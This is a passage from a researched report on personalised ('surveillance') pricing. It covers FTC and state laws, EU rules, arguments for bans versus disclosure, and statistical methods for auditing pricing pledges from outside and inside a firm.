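A company's duty to disclose depends on what buyers reasonably expect. The FTC assumes that people who look at a shelf or a product page expect the same price as anyone else looking at the same time. It accepts that they expect ride prices to vary by neighbourhood and insurance premiums to vary by person. If personalised pricing became common and well known, fewer customers would expect uniform prices, and the duty to disclose would weaken. An airline could already argue that many of its customers don't expect uniform fares, because they believe that repeated searches raise the price.

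A shopper who has heard Walmart's chief executive say "We price the product, not the person" has good reason to expect the same price as her neighbour. If a retailer with a pledge like that personalised its prices, the FTC could use the pledge as evidence of what customers expected, even if the pledge's wording did not rule out the practice.

The FTC's second theory, unfairness, doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh. Ben can't avoid a $30 surcharge he doesn't know about. The FTC argues that sellers may be able to deliver any benefits of personalised pricing without hiding it. That seems right for a discount, which works only if the customer hears about it. Secrecy is more useful to sellers when they charge higher prices, since customers who knew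 what triggered the increase could change their behaviour.

A company could also get into legal trouble over data it gets from vendors. According to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, businesses would be expected to verify that their data vendors had obtained proper consent. A hotel that bought income estimates from a data broker, for example, couldn't assume that guests had agreed to have those estimates used for pricing.

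Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said when he announced the draft policy that the agency lacks the authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. The draft takes no position on whether a fully disclosed personalised price could still be unfair. It wouldn't bind the courts, so the FTC would have to prove each violation under existing law. According to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026), courts and state officials often treat such statements as a guide to what is deceptive, so a final version could have more influence than its non-binding status suggests.

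The comment period closed in September. NetChoice objected that the FTC lacks evidence of a widespread problem. That is a reasonable argument against making the policy a priority, but a weak one against the legal theory, because a single hidden surcharge can be deceptive even if the practice is rare. Campaigners such as Consumer Reports have pressed legislators for bans, which go further than anything the FTC can offer. By 5 December there was no sign of a final policy.

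### What state laws let people check

States can go further than the FTC, and several have. Their laws differ a good deal in how easily anybody could catch a violation.

| Law | What it covers | Treatment of discounts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State: disclosure, in force | Prices that an algorithm sets using personal data, with some exceptions | Most need the notice too | Attorney general; up to $1,000 per violation |
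| Maryland: ban, in force | Higher prices for food at large shops and delivery services | Promotions and loyalty benefits allowed | Attorney general's office; up to $10,000 per violation, after 45 days to fix it |
| Connecticut: ban and disclosure, enacted | Retail sellers and delivery services | Group discounts and loyalty schemes allowed | Attorney general; presumably up to $5,000 per wilful violation |
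| New York City: ban, passed by the council | Retailers and other businesses | "Bona fide" discounts allowed | City consumer department; up to $1,000 per violation |
| California: ban, not enacted | Goods sold by retailers | Allowed on published, equal terms | Earlier versions named public prosecutors |

New York's disclosure law requires the algorithm notice that Target displays on its website. The National Retail Federation challenged the law in court, arguing that it forced shops to display a misleading warning in breach of the First Amendment. In October 2025 a federal judge, Jed Rakoff, dismissed the case because the notice is a plain factual statement. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) confirms that the law survived and puts the penalty at up to $1,000 per violation. If each price shown to each customer counted as a violation, 10,000 missing notices could cost a company up to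 $10 million.

New York requires companies to disclose when an algorithm used personal data to set a price, so a company that shows no notice is implying that it didn't use one this way. Customers can't tell when a required notice is missing, but a single leaked data file could reveal it. There is little public evidence on how well companies comply. Target shows its notice only after the customer clicks an icon, and regulators could reasonably ask whether that meets the law's requirement that disclosure be clear and conspicuous.

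In June 2026 New York's legislature also passed a ban, the One Fair Price Act. According to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), it would bar businesses from setting individual prices using data such as purchase history, real-time location or inferred household size. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it. Olshan (2026) notes that the bill allows coupons, loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as veterans. It would also require companies to disclose any automated pricing, so shoppers might see notices on prices that involve no personal data. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue, and American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) urges Hochul to restore it. Smalley reports that other advocates worry she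 will weaken the bill.

New York City's council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November, a month after Seattle's became law. To support the ban, the council cited a whistleblower from a big ride-hailing company who said that its app charged people more when their phone battery was low. Smalley doesn't name the person or the company. Uber has said explicitly that battery level doesn't affect its prices or promotions, so evidence that it did would make an unusually simple deception case.

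Maryland's law, in force since 1 October, bans only higher prices for a particular customer, and it covers most groceries but no other goods. Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026) notes an exception for customers who consent. A supermarket might try to obtain that consent in the terms of its loyalty card. Because promotions are exempt, an outsider who finds two different prices can't tell an unlawful surcharge from a lawful discount.

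The penalties are also weaker than they look. Under the bill published by the Maryland General Assembly, the attorney general's office must give a company 45 days to fix a violation, and can't bring a case if the company does so. Customers can't sue. If a chain earned an extra $50,000 a month from unlawful prices and the office noticed after a year, the chain could stop, keep the $600,000 and pay no penalty, unless fixing the violation includes paying refunds.

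Connecticut's law, signed in May, applies to retail sellers and third-party delivery services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*. ICSC, a trade group for shopping centres, says a business must disclose its use of personal data in an online price unless it was offering a discount. A company using the hotel's coupon strategy might therefore not have to disclose anything. Consumer Reports wants the state to exempt only discounts whose terms are public. Lawyers disagree about when the pricing rules start, with Inside Privacy (2026) giving 1 October 2026 and Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026) giving 2027. New Jersey has banned the use of personal data to set prices for groceries and some household goods.

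### The California bill

California's proposed ban would have been the easiest to check. The text in CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026) counts "random variations in prices to different consumers" online as surveillance pricing. If that rule had applied to Instacart's tests, two shoppers' simultaneous screenshots could have been strong evidence of a violation, even if neither shopper knew how Instacart assigned the prices. But companies would lose a good way to learn about demand, including price tests that lead to lower prices.

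The bill was also stricter about discounts, requiring a personalised discount to be "verifiably lower" than a genuine price that was public and widely available. A shop could send a coupon to someone who had left a kettle in an online basket, but only if everyone with the same kettle in their basket got the same offer and the shop used no other personal data to decide. For several kinds of discount, the retailer had to be able to show that it had met the conditions, whereas in a Section 5 case the FTC has to prove that the retailer did something wrong.

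The bill covered goods but not services, so it did not apply to flights, hotel rooms or Uber rides. The final version appears to have dropped an earlier clause that let prosecutors seek penalties and consumers seek injunctions.

The Assembly passed the bill by 42 votes to 21 in May, and the Senate passed an amended version by 22 to 14 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly then missed that night's midnight deadline to approve the Senate's changes. Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk* reports that the next session starts on 7 December, when supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

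### European law

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell customers before they buy if the price was personalised by automated decision-making. The rule doesn't apply to dynamic pricing that ignores who the buyer is. Sellers don't have to explain which data they used or whether the price went up, so the notice is about as informative as New York's. When national authorities act together on violations that affect several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

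However, the directive exempts most passenger transport from this duty, so an online clothes shop has to disclose a personalised price but an airline doesn't. A separate directive on unfair commercial practices does cover airlines, and it forbids misleading statements about how a company calculates a price. Under that directive, a company that claims to follow an industry code of conduct also acts unlawfully if it breaks a firm commitment in the code that is "capable of being verified" and the breach misleads customers into a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. A promise that one company posts on its own website may not count as a code, but the general ban on misleading statements would still apply to it.

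The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives buyers protections that most Americans lack. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data to set prices and must tell people what it uses the data for. Customers can request a copy of their data, as the British Uber drivers did under the UK's version of the law. They also have rights against fully automated decisions that affect them significantly, including a right to an explanation. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Lawyers still argue about whether a higher price affects a buyer significantly enough for these rights to apply. An extra 30 cents on a box of eggs surely doesn't, but an insurance price too high for someone to pay probably does. Fines for breaking the law can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

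The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add stricter rules on personalised pricing. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal around the end of 2026.

### Should governments ban personalised pricing or require disclosure?

The main argument against bans is that they would take discounts away from people who need them. After California's bill failed, Rachel Michelin of the California Retailers Association told Gizmodo that a law against unfair price increases shouldn't endanger the discounts and loyalty schemes shoppers have chosen to join. Some evidence supports this concern. Small employers tended to pay less under ZipRecruiter's personalised prices than they would have at the most profitable single price, and most riders gained in the Liftago simulation.

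State Senator Catherine Blakespear had addressed the same objection when she spoke for the bill, before it failed. She pointed out that shops offered sales and coupons long before surveillance pricing existed. The bill, she said, would stop companies from using personal information to set prices that can be inflated "and then artificially discounted". Its text would indeed have allowed most discounts to continue on equal terms, including student rates, loyalty offers and abandoned-basket coupons.

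Some people would still lose out. A shop that has to publish its criteria can offer a discount to students or pensioners, but not to someone who is short of money this month and fits no published group. In the four-buyer example, that could be the person who only buys at $3. A seller could offer a low-income rate to anyone who proves they qualify, though paperwork or embarrassment will stop some people from applying. But a seller who targets people who will buy only at a lower price isn't necessarily targeting poor people. A rich bargain-hunter may get the coupon while a poorer customer with no other shop nearby pays full price.

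Disclosure avoids this problem because companies can keep every discount they are willing to disclose. Critics usually object that customers can't act on the notice. New York's version doesn't tell Ben whether he is paying more or less than other people, and if every website displays it, he can't avoid personalised pricing by shopping elsewhere. The FTC replies that informed customers can browse privately, correct wrong data or choose another shop. Its proposed notice would help more than New York's, because someone who learns that her account history affected the price can log out and check again.

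But that reply doesn't work for several of the FTC's examples, such as a hotel charging more because a guest is travelling to a funeral, a delivery company charging more to people who can't easily leave home, and a ride-hailing company charging more to someone with a medical emergency. A passenger on the way to hospital won't open a private browser and compare fares. A ban is much easier to defend in cases like these, and nobody would lose a discount.

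## Testing a pledge from outside the firm

Nobody can enforce a pledge without knowing whether the firm is keeping it. Regulators can demand a company's records, but shoppers, journalists and most researchers have to rely on an outside test, which uses only prices that buyers can see. The tests of Instacart, Uber and Lyft found price differences that could have several explanations. A better-designed test can rule out most of these without the company's help.

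### The claim under test

Most pledges amount to the claim that, for a given market state, the price doesn't depend on who asks. If the hotel keeps such a pledge, swapping Ana for Ben shouldn't change the quote, except by chance.

We can write the price that one buyer sees as a sum of four parts:

*price* = *m* + *t* + *r* + *d*

- *m* is the price that the market state would produce for anybody.
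- *t* is timing noise, which arises because two requests rarely reach the same computer at exactly the same moment. Hannak and colleagues, who audited 16 shopping and travel websites in 2014, found that a retailer's data centres could return different results for the same search.
- *r* is the effect of any random price test.
- *d* is the personal effect, the part that depends on data about the buyer.

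The pledge says that *d* is zero for everyone. Lyft's, taken literally, rules out *r* as well.

A single quote of $130 can't tell us the size of any of these parts. But if Ana and Ben ask at the same moment, we can subtract one price from the other, and *m* disappears:

*Ben's price* − *Ana's price* = (*t*<sub>Ben</sub> − *t*<sub>Ana</sub>) + (*r*<sub>Ben</sub> − *r*<sub>Ana</sub>) + (*d*<sub>Ben</sub> − *d*<sub>Ana</sub>)

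This is convenient because the tester doesn't need to know how many rooms are left or what rival hotels charge. Karan, Balepur and Sundaram reach the same result with a causal diagram in *Your Browsing History May Cost You*. They add that a comparison site such as Kayak might itself respond to the buyer, so the seller isn't necessarily responsible for a price gap between two profiles.

The sum is a simplification. If the hotel adds a surcharge for Ben only when it is nearly full, *d* depends on *m*, and a test on a quiet Tuesday will miss the surcharge. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison in different conditions.

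### Which comparison isolates which part

| Comparison, with requests at the same moment | What can cause a difference |
|---|---|
| One account, two requests | Timing noise, and any random test that picks a new price for each request |
| Two identical new accounts | Timing noise and any random price test |
| Many pairs of accounts that differ in one trait | On average, only that trait |
| The same accounts on many occasions | Anything that sticks to an account, such as a personal effect or a lasting random group |

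The third comparison long predates online shopping. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* traces it to studies in which researchers sent employers paired job applications that differed only in one randomised characteristic. *Sandvig v. Sessions*, a US court opinion about researchers who audit websites, likens online tests to paired tests for housing discrimination.

A tester needs identical accounts to measure how much prices vary when the users don't differ. Suppose a browser that identifies itself as Firefox gets a different price from one that identifies itself as Safari. The website might charge Safari users more, or it might be running a random price test. Hannak and colleagues add a second Firefox browser to distinguish between these explanations. If prices differ between the two Firefox browsers as often as between Firefox and Safari, there is no evidence that the browser affects the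 price.

The researchers also compared the prices shown to volunteers with those shown in blank browsers. In one case, a hotel was listed at $565 in two blank browsers and $633 in a volunteer's. Where prices differed noticeably, the volunteers' prices were higher on average. But the researchers couldn't work out why, because each volunteer had a different browser, history and set of accounts.

To find causes, the researchers built accounts with known histories. Every night for a week, on each of several travel websites, one account booked the most expensive hotel in the results and another booked the cheapest, using reservations that they could cancel for free. Two more accounts only clicked on expensive or cheap hotels, and two did nothing. Free cancellation made this a clever and inexpensive way to create a purchase history. However, each history belonged to only one account per website,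 so if a website randomly assigned an account to a group and kept it there, the effect of the group could look like an effect of the account's history.

Repeated quotes from the same people don't fully solve that problem either. Each volunteer in the Consumer Reports test of Uber and Lyft checked several routes, so one could check whether the same people kept getting the higher base prices. If prices had nothing to do with the rider, the chance of one person landing in the top half on ten routes in a row would be 1 in 1,024. Among 50 volunteers, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing this at least once. But, as with Instacart, the same pattern could appear if the firm randomly assigned people to price groups and kept them there. To rule this out, the tester needs many accounts and must decide at random which ones get the trait being tested.

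The seller must also be able to see the trait. Karan and colleagues call this "consensus" between tester and seller. They had automated browsers visit websites that earlier researchers had associated with older people, then search for flights and hotels. Two lists of websites, both meant to represent older people, led to quite different prices, so the results are not reliable evidence about age. The researchers could claim only that the browsers had visited different websites.

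Their study also compared flight prices on Kayak, using nine browsing profiles that made the same searches simultaneously, which gave 4.2 million comparisons. For the worst combination of profile and seller, the estimated loss was about $6 per ticket, when the average ticket cost $270. But no two profiles were identical, so the researchers had to estimate the noise with a statistical model. The model implies that two profiles would see different flight prices 8.3% of the time by chance alone, yet only about 4.5% of the comparisons showed any difference. This may be because the model assumes the same base rate for every seller, including those that hardly ever vary their prices. The dollar figures call for some caution until somebody measures the noise directly by adding a second blank profile.

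### How many quotes a test needs

Suppose the hotel charges people like Ben 3% more, and that quotes for the same room have a standard deviation of 15% because they arrive at different times. A tester could collect quotes from people like Ben and, separately, from people like Ana, and compare the averages. The number of quotes needed in each group is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the quotes and *δ* is the true effect. The difference between two averages has a standard error of *σ* × √(2/*n*). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the test would detect it only half the time, because chance would push the result below the threshold as often as above it. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detection to 80%. So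 *δ* must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for *n* gives the formula.

With *σ* = 15% and *δ* = 3%, *n* is about 392 in each group, or 784 quotes altogether.

Now suppose the tester pairs the quotes, so that an account like Ben's and one like Ana's ask within the same minute. The market state mostly cancels, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 5%. The formula loses its factor of 2, because each pair already supplies a difference:

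*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² / 3² ≈ 22 pairs

Pairing cuts the test from 784 quotes to 44. (In practice one would want a couple of extra pairs, since the formula is slightly optimistic for small samples.)

Smaller effects are much harder to detect, because halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. If the hotel added 3% for only one in ten of the people with the trait, the average effect would be 0.3%, and the tester would need about 2,180 pairs. This is a serious limitation, since a company might well target a small group.

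Each pair also has to use different accounts. Suppose the 5% spread consists of a 4% part that persists for each account (because accounts stay in randomly assigned groups, say) and a 3% part that varies randomly from quote to quote. The squares of the parts add, since 4² + 3² = 5². Repeating quotes from the same accounts reduces only the 3% part, so even with unlimited quotes, the tester would still need about 14 pairs of accounts.

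A good test of the hotel's pledge could use four new accounts in each round, two with a history of expensive bookings and two without. Price differences between accounts of the same kind would measure the noise, and differences between the two kinds would measure the personal effect. Averaging two accounts on each side also reduces the noise, so by the same formula about 11 rounds would be enough, and the tester could measure the noise while still using 44 accounts in total.

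A tester can also study several traits in one experiment instead of testing each separately. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an experiment on how language models choose between hotels, randomises the features of the options and estimates how much each one affects the choice. A price tester could randomise device, postcode and loyalty membership in the same way.

### Why the gap between highest and lowest misleads

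News reports usually lead with the gap between the highest and lowest price. It is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of people who look. If prices vary only because of normally distributed noise, the expected gap is:

| Observers | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Gap if the standard deviation is 5% of the fare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 22% |

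Even if a company personalises nothing, the gap between its highest and lowest fares will tend to look bigger when 50 people test it than when 10 do. Consumer Reports gave the FTC a median gap of 42.4% for Uber and Lyft, from sessions with 33 to 65 volunteers. With 50 people and normally distributed fares, a standard deviation of about 8% of the average fare is enough to make the highest fare 42% above the lowest. This is only a rough guide, because real fares come in clusters and include discounts, but it suggests that the gap alone is weak evidence that anyone's fare was personalised.

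The gap between the highest and lowest prices is also based on only two people, and it doesn't show whether the same two would be at the extremes again tomorrow. A more useful report would give the average price difference between matched accounts, with its margin of error, and how often identical accounts were shown different prices. It would also list base prices and discounts separately.

### Where the quotes can come from

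The best design is no use without data, and every source has drawbacks:

| Source | Main bias | Cost | Legal risk and terms of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accounts | No real life behind the account | Low per quote, but histories take work | Highest; often break the terms |
| Volunteers | People choose to join and make mistakes | Recruiting and supervising | Fairly low; terms may limit sharing |
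| Browser tools | Only people willing to install one; miss phone apps | High at first, then low | Terms may ban automated collection |
| Donated receipts and records | Only completed purchases, often few donors | Slow to collect and clean | Fairly low with consent |
| Official trip records | Only completed trips; riders usually unidentifiable | Low if published | Lowest |

**Invented accounts** give the tester the most control, but they have traditionally followed simple scripts and not behaved much like people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to fix this by having a language model operate 1,120 accounts on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts. They always gave the model the persona's true age, gender and location, so its behaviour didn't depend on what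 the account displayed, but some accounts showed X a different age, gender or location. Any average difference in what X showed the accounts should therefore come from the displayed trait.

The study measured posts instead of prices, but its design would also work for a shop that shows prices to logged-in users. Averaged over all personas, the displayed traits had almost no effect, but for particular personas they had effects in opposite directions. A price test that looked only at the average could therefore miss a hotel that charged some older guests more and others less. Testing each group separately risks false alarms, because 14 personas and three traits make 42 comparisons, and about two of those would seem significant by chance. Morosini and colleagues found roughly twice as many significant effects as chance would predict, which suggests that some are real, but perhaps half are false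 alarms.

The accounts browsed at a human pace and used internet addresses that matched their supposed locations, but they still faced temporary locks that required email verification.

American researchers used to worry that using invented accounts was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Several of them, including Hannak's co-author Christo Wilson, challenged the law in court. In March 2020 a judge ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under the Act. ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* calls the ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion". The ruling also doesn't stop a company from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract. In interviews reported by Lawfare, researchers who probe computer systems mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk.

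Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) point out in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that laws against fraud, which have had less attention than the hacking law, can cover false names and other misleading information. The Supreme Court narrowed the hacking law in 2021, and the Justice Department said the next year that it would avoid charging good-faith security research under it, but neither change affects the fraud laws. The risk is presumably small for someone who only looks at prices, and greater for someone who uses an invented account to claim a new customer's coupon.

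Volunteers have real histories, which makes them better for detecting whether anything is happening to actual customers. They can also be cheap. Hannak and colleagues paid people $1 each to let a script run searches in their browsers for about 45 minutes. Consumer Reports (2022) warns in a guide to auditing algorithms that volunteers may not be typical, may misreport what they see, and differ in so many ways that causes are hard to establish. A company's terms might also forbid them to share what they see, although American courts have sometimes refused to enforce terms that restrict publishing test results.

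Browser tools avoid copying errors by recording prices automatically. The $heriff extension did this for the 2013 study of online shops, but *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* reports that linking the prices to users' personal information still needed much more work. Making that link would mean collecting sensitive data. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) describes a project with a professional research panel, whose caution led to extra filters that removed personal data. Such filters protect participants, but they might also delete the browsing history a price tester wants to study. Companies can also block these tools. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were sharing the adverts they saw, according to Consumer Reports.

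**Donated receipts and records** require no test setup, because people hand over what they already have. But a receipt exists only if somebody bought something. Suppose the hotel quotes $100 to 100 people and $130 to another 100, all of whom respond as Ana does, so that 50 of the first group book and 30 of the second. The average quote was $115, but the average receipt shows about $111. Receipts therefore tend to underrepresent high quotes. Two receipts also rarely come from the same moment, so comparing them doesn't cancel out the effect of the market state.

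Records that people obtain through data protection law contain much more information. Binns and colleagues typically received 40 to 45 files for each British Uber driver. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request the files. The researchers removed names and scrambled the identification numbers so that only the driver or the non-profit could reverse the process.

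A hundred hotel guests in Britain or the EU might request their files in the same way and look for a field such as "price sensitivity", which comparing prices would not reveal. This falls between an outside test and an inside audit, because the company supplies the data and decides how to record them. Finding such a field would justify further investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the hotel had used it to set a price. The number of donors matters as well as the number of records, and *FairFare* had only 45 drivers.

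**Official trip records** cover far more journeys than volunteers could. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory used trip data from Oregon to calculate that Uber kept 44% of what riders paid and Lyft 52%, according to Consumer Reports. Such records can show how fares differ between neighbourhoods, but without information about riders they can't show whether two people would have got different fares for the same trip.

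The sensible way to test most pledges is to start with volunteers, then use invented accounts to look for the cause of any differences, as Hannak and colleagues did.

### What a null result means

Suppose a tester compares 22 pairs of accounts and finds that the ones with expensive histories pay 0.5% more on average. If the differences between paired accounts have a standard deviation of 5%, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.7% to 2.7%. The result isn't statistically significant, but it would be wrong to say that the test found no personalisation. The test gives good evidence against an average surcharge of 3% or more for that kind of history, though a 2% surcharge is still quite possible.

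For sellers whose prices rarely change, it can be simpler to count the matched pairs that see different prices. If 100 pairs all see identical prices, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such pairs would differ. That is reassuring for most customers, but a supermarket chain with ten million customers could still be overcharging many of them.

A null result also applies only to the traits, prices and places tested. Karan and colleagues found minimal price differences between their profiles at Macy's, even though its website used 50 trackers. They point out that Macy's could still personalise prices for customers who log in, send them different coupons, or vary prices by location. It could also raise the price of everything in the men's section, which would affect men most even if every visitor saw the same price for each shirt.

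Two studies of flight prices seem to conflict. Hannak and colleagues report that Vissers and colleagues found no evidence of price discrimination on the websites of 25 major airlines. The later Kayak study did find differences in flight prices. Both could be right, because 25 of the 34 flight sellers in the Kayak data were third parties, not airlines. The Kayak study also used browsers that weren't logged in to any accounts, so it couldn't have detected an airline that personalised fares only for logged-in frequent flyers.

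A seller might also recognise test accounts and treat them differently from real customers.

Outside tests are better at disproving a pledge than at confirming one. If many accounts randomly assigned a certain purchase history are consistently shown higher base prices than otherwise identical accounts, that is strong evidence that the company is breaking its pledge. Matching prices are weaker evidence that it is keeping the pledge, because it could still be using a trait that nobody thought to test.

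## Inspecting the pricing system inside the firm

An inside audit uses the firm's own data, logs, software or staff. Outside testers have to guess which traits might affect a price, but an inside auditor can look up which traits the software receives. She can also rerun old quotes to see what the price would have been for a different customer. How much she can establish depends on what the firm lets her see.

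### What each level of access can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give a system inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as source code, training data and the company's own test results. For a pricing system, the levels might look like this:

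| What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | What staff are supposed to do | Whether they do it |
| List of data fields | Which facts about a buyer could affect the price | Whether a listed field has any effect |
| Vendor contract | Which data the vendor may receive and use | Which data it really receives |
| Logs of quotes | What each buyer saw, when, and from what inputs | What another buyer would have seen |
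| Running model | How the price changes when an input changes | Discounts that another system adds |
| Training data and objective | What the model learned from and what managers told it to maximise | Which prices customers saw |

A written policy is a reasonable place to start. Spivack recommends that retailers sort data into types that are always, sometimes or never permitted in pricing, and track where each field came from. An auditor can then compare the policy with the fields the software receives.

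But a policy shows little without evidence that staff follow it. After Britain's FCA banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones, it asked 66 firms for the records supporting their formal statements of compliance. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing attestation multi-firm review* (2022), only 11 firms sent records that met its expectations. Another 27 described their controls clearly but sent no evidence that the controls worked, and the other 28 sent too little detail. Some firms simply asserted that their pricing model treated new and existing customers alike.

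The other 55 may still have been following the rule. The FCA met the managers responsible at 15 firms and was generally satisfied that better evidence existed. Each statement had to come from one named senior manager or director, which gave that person a strong reason to ask for proof. The FCA's *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) removed the annual statement from August 2025.

A hotel that rents its pricing software may be unable to give an auditor full access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a company using another firm's model typically has the logs and settings but not the model's internals or training data. The hotel's contract with the vendor therefore needs to give auditors access to those as well.

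### The replay test

With the logs and the running software, an auditor can test directly whether customer data change prices. For the hotel, she would:

1. Pick 10,000 quotes at random from the log.
2. Run each request again, unchanged, on the version of the software that the hotel was using at the time. If the prices don't match the log, then the log, the software or the recorded inputs must be wrong.
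3. Keep the market state the same, including the date, the rooms left and rivals' prices, but swap in the customer fields of another randomly chosen guest. If the hotel was running a random price test, she also keeps the original test group.
4. Count how many prices change.

Suppose none of the 10,000 quotes change. If swapping changes a share *p* of all quotes, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

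For a hotel group that issues a million quotes a day, 0.03% is still 300 quotes. The test could also miss a surcharge that applies to very few people. If the group overcharges one guest in 100,000, a random swap changes the price in only about two quotes in 100,000, and the auditor has roughly an 82% chance of finding nothing. Replays take little extra work once the system is running, though. A million replays with no price changes would lower the limit to 0.0003%, and the auditor could also deliberately test unusual customer profiles.

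Blanking the customer fields, instead of swapping them, can suggest whether the data lowered or raised a customer's price. If Ana's logged price was $100 and the software quotes $130 without her data, the $100 looks like a discount. If the software quotes $100 without customer data, Ben's $130 looks like a surcharge. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the software may fill the blanks with an arbitrary default, and a hotel that had never used the data might have chosen a different price.

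The replay test detects direct use of whatever fields the auditor swaps, even if the hotel's managers didn't know the software was using them. But it misses proxies among the fields she leaves unchanged. If she had treated a visitor's location as part of the market state at Staples, she would have found no price changes, even though distance to a rival shop was a proxy for income.

It also misses discounts computed by another system. The hotel's pricing software might return $130 for everybody while a separate email system sends Ana a $30 coupon. To catch this, the auditor has to replay the whole process through to payment and compare the results with the amounts customers were charged.

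### Testing for proxies

A proxy test checks whether, for a given market state, the price still predicts a personal trait. Suppose the hotel charges $130 to guests with new phones and $100 to everyone else for the same room at the same moment. If 70% of its richer guests and 30% of its poorer guests have new phones, the richer guests see an average price of $121 and the poorer guests $109. Income doesn't appear in the software, so swapping purchase histories and income estimates wouldn't change the prices.

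The auditor could find this rule by swapping the phone as well. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of methods for testing software, notes that changing only a sensitive trait ignores how that trait is related to other features. Deciding which other features to swap is harder. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that browsing history can reveal someone's gender even when no single page does. Practitioners often rate proxies as low, medium or high, but according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), it isn't clear how to set thresholds that work across demographic groups.

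Computer scientists have also looked for proxies inside models. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) formally defines proxy use and summarises a method for detecting it, but the method relies on a separate judgement about which uses are inappropriate. For example, a delivery company may have to use postcodes to calculate its costs, even though postcodes also carry information about income.

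A remaining price gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a firm broke its pledge. *Evaluation Paper 25/2* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the British ban using insurers' own policy data. Existing home insurance customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the ban and £49.17 more after it. When the FCA investigated firms whose figures looked suspicious, it generally found technical errors or a legitimate explanation.

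### Why the usual margin of error can be wrong

An auditor would normally run the proxy test as a regression. She fits a formula that predicts the price from the market state and the trait, then checks whether the trait's coefficient is further from zero than chance would explain. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows that the usual way of calculating how far chance could move the coefficient is wrong for most pricing algorithms.

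The usual calculation treats the gap between each real price and the formula's prediction as random noise. But pricing software is usually deterministic, so the same request always gets the same price. The gap exists because the auditor's formula is simpler than the firm's, and it may be systematically larger for some groups than for others. The two ways of estimating the uncertainty are:

- usual: *s*² (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹
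- corrected: (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ (Σ *r*ᵢ² *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ) (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

Here *X* is the table of customer profiles in the audit, *x*ᵢ is one profile and *r*ᵢ is the formula's error for it. The usual version uses the average squared error, *s*², for every profile, while the corrected version uses each profile's own error. The remaining uncertainty comes from which profiles the auditor happened to sample. Many economists already use the corrected version by default, but for a different reason.

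Huang and Hooker applied this to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from 34 insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry. After accounting for local claims costs and whether the zip code was in Chicago, premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes where most residents weren't white. The corrected margins of error ranged from 31% smaller to 78% larger than the usual ones, but the price gaps were big enough to detect either way.

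All 34 insurers failed the test because every gap exceeded a tolerance of 5% of the average premium, or $18.51. This result depends on the tolerance chosen. Huang and Hooker also required the ratio between premiums to stay within a looser limit of 25%, and the smallest gap, about 9%, was well below that.

The correction mattered much more in their proxy test. They ran each insurer's regression twice, with and without an indicator for mostly non-white zip codes, and measured how far the coefficient on local claims costs moved. A large shift would suggest that claims costs had been standing in for race. The variance of the difference between two estimates, *a* and *b*, is:

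Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)

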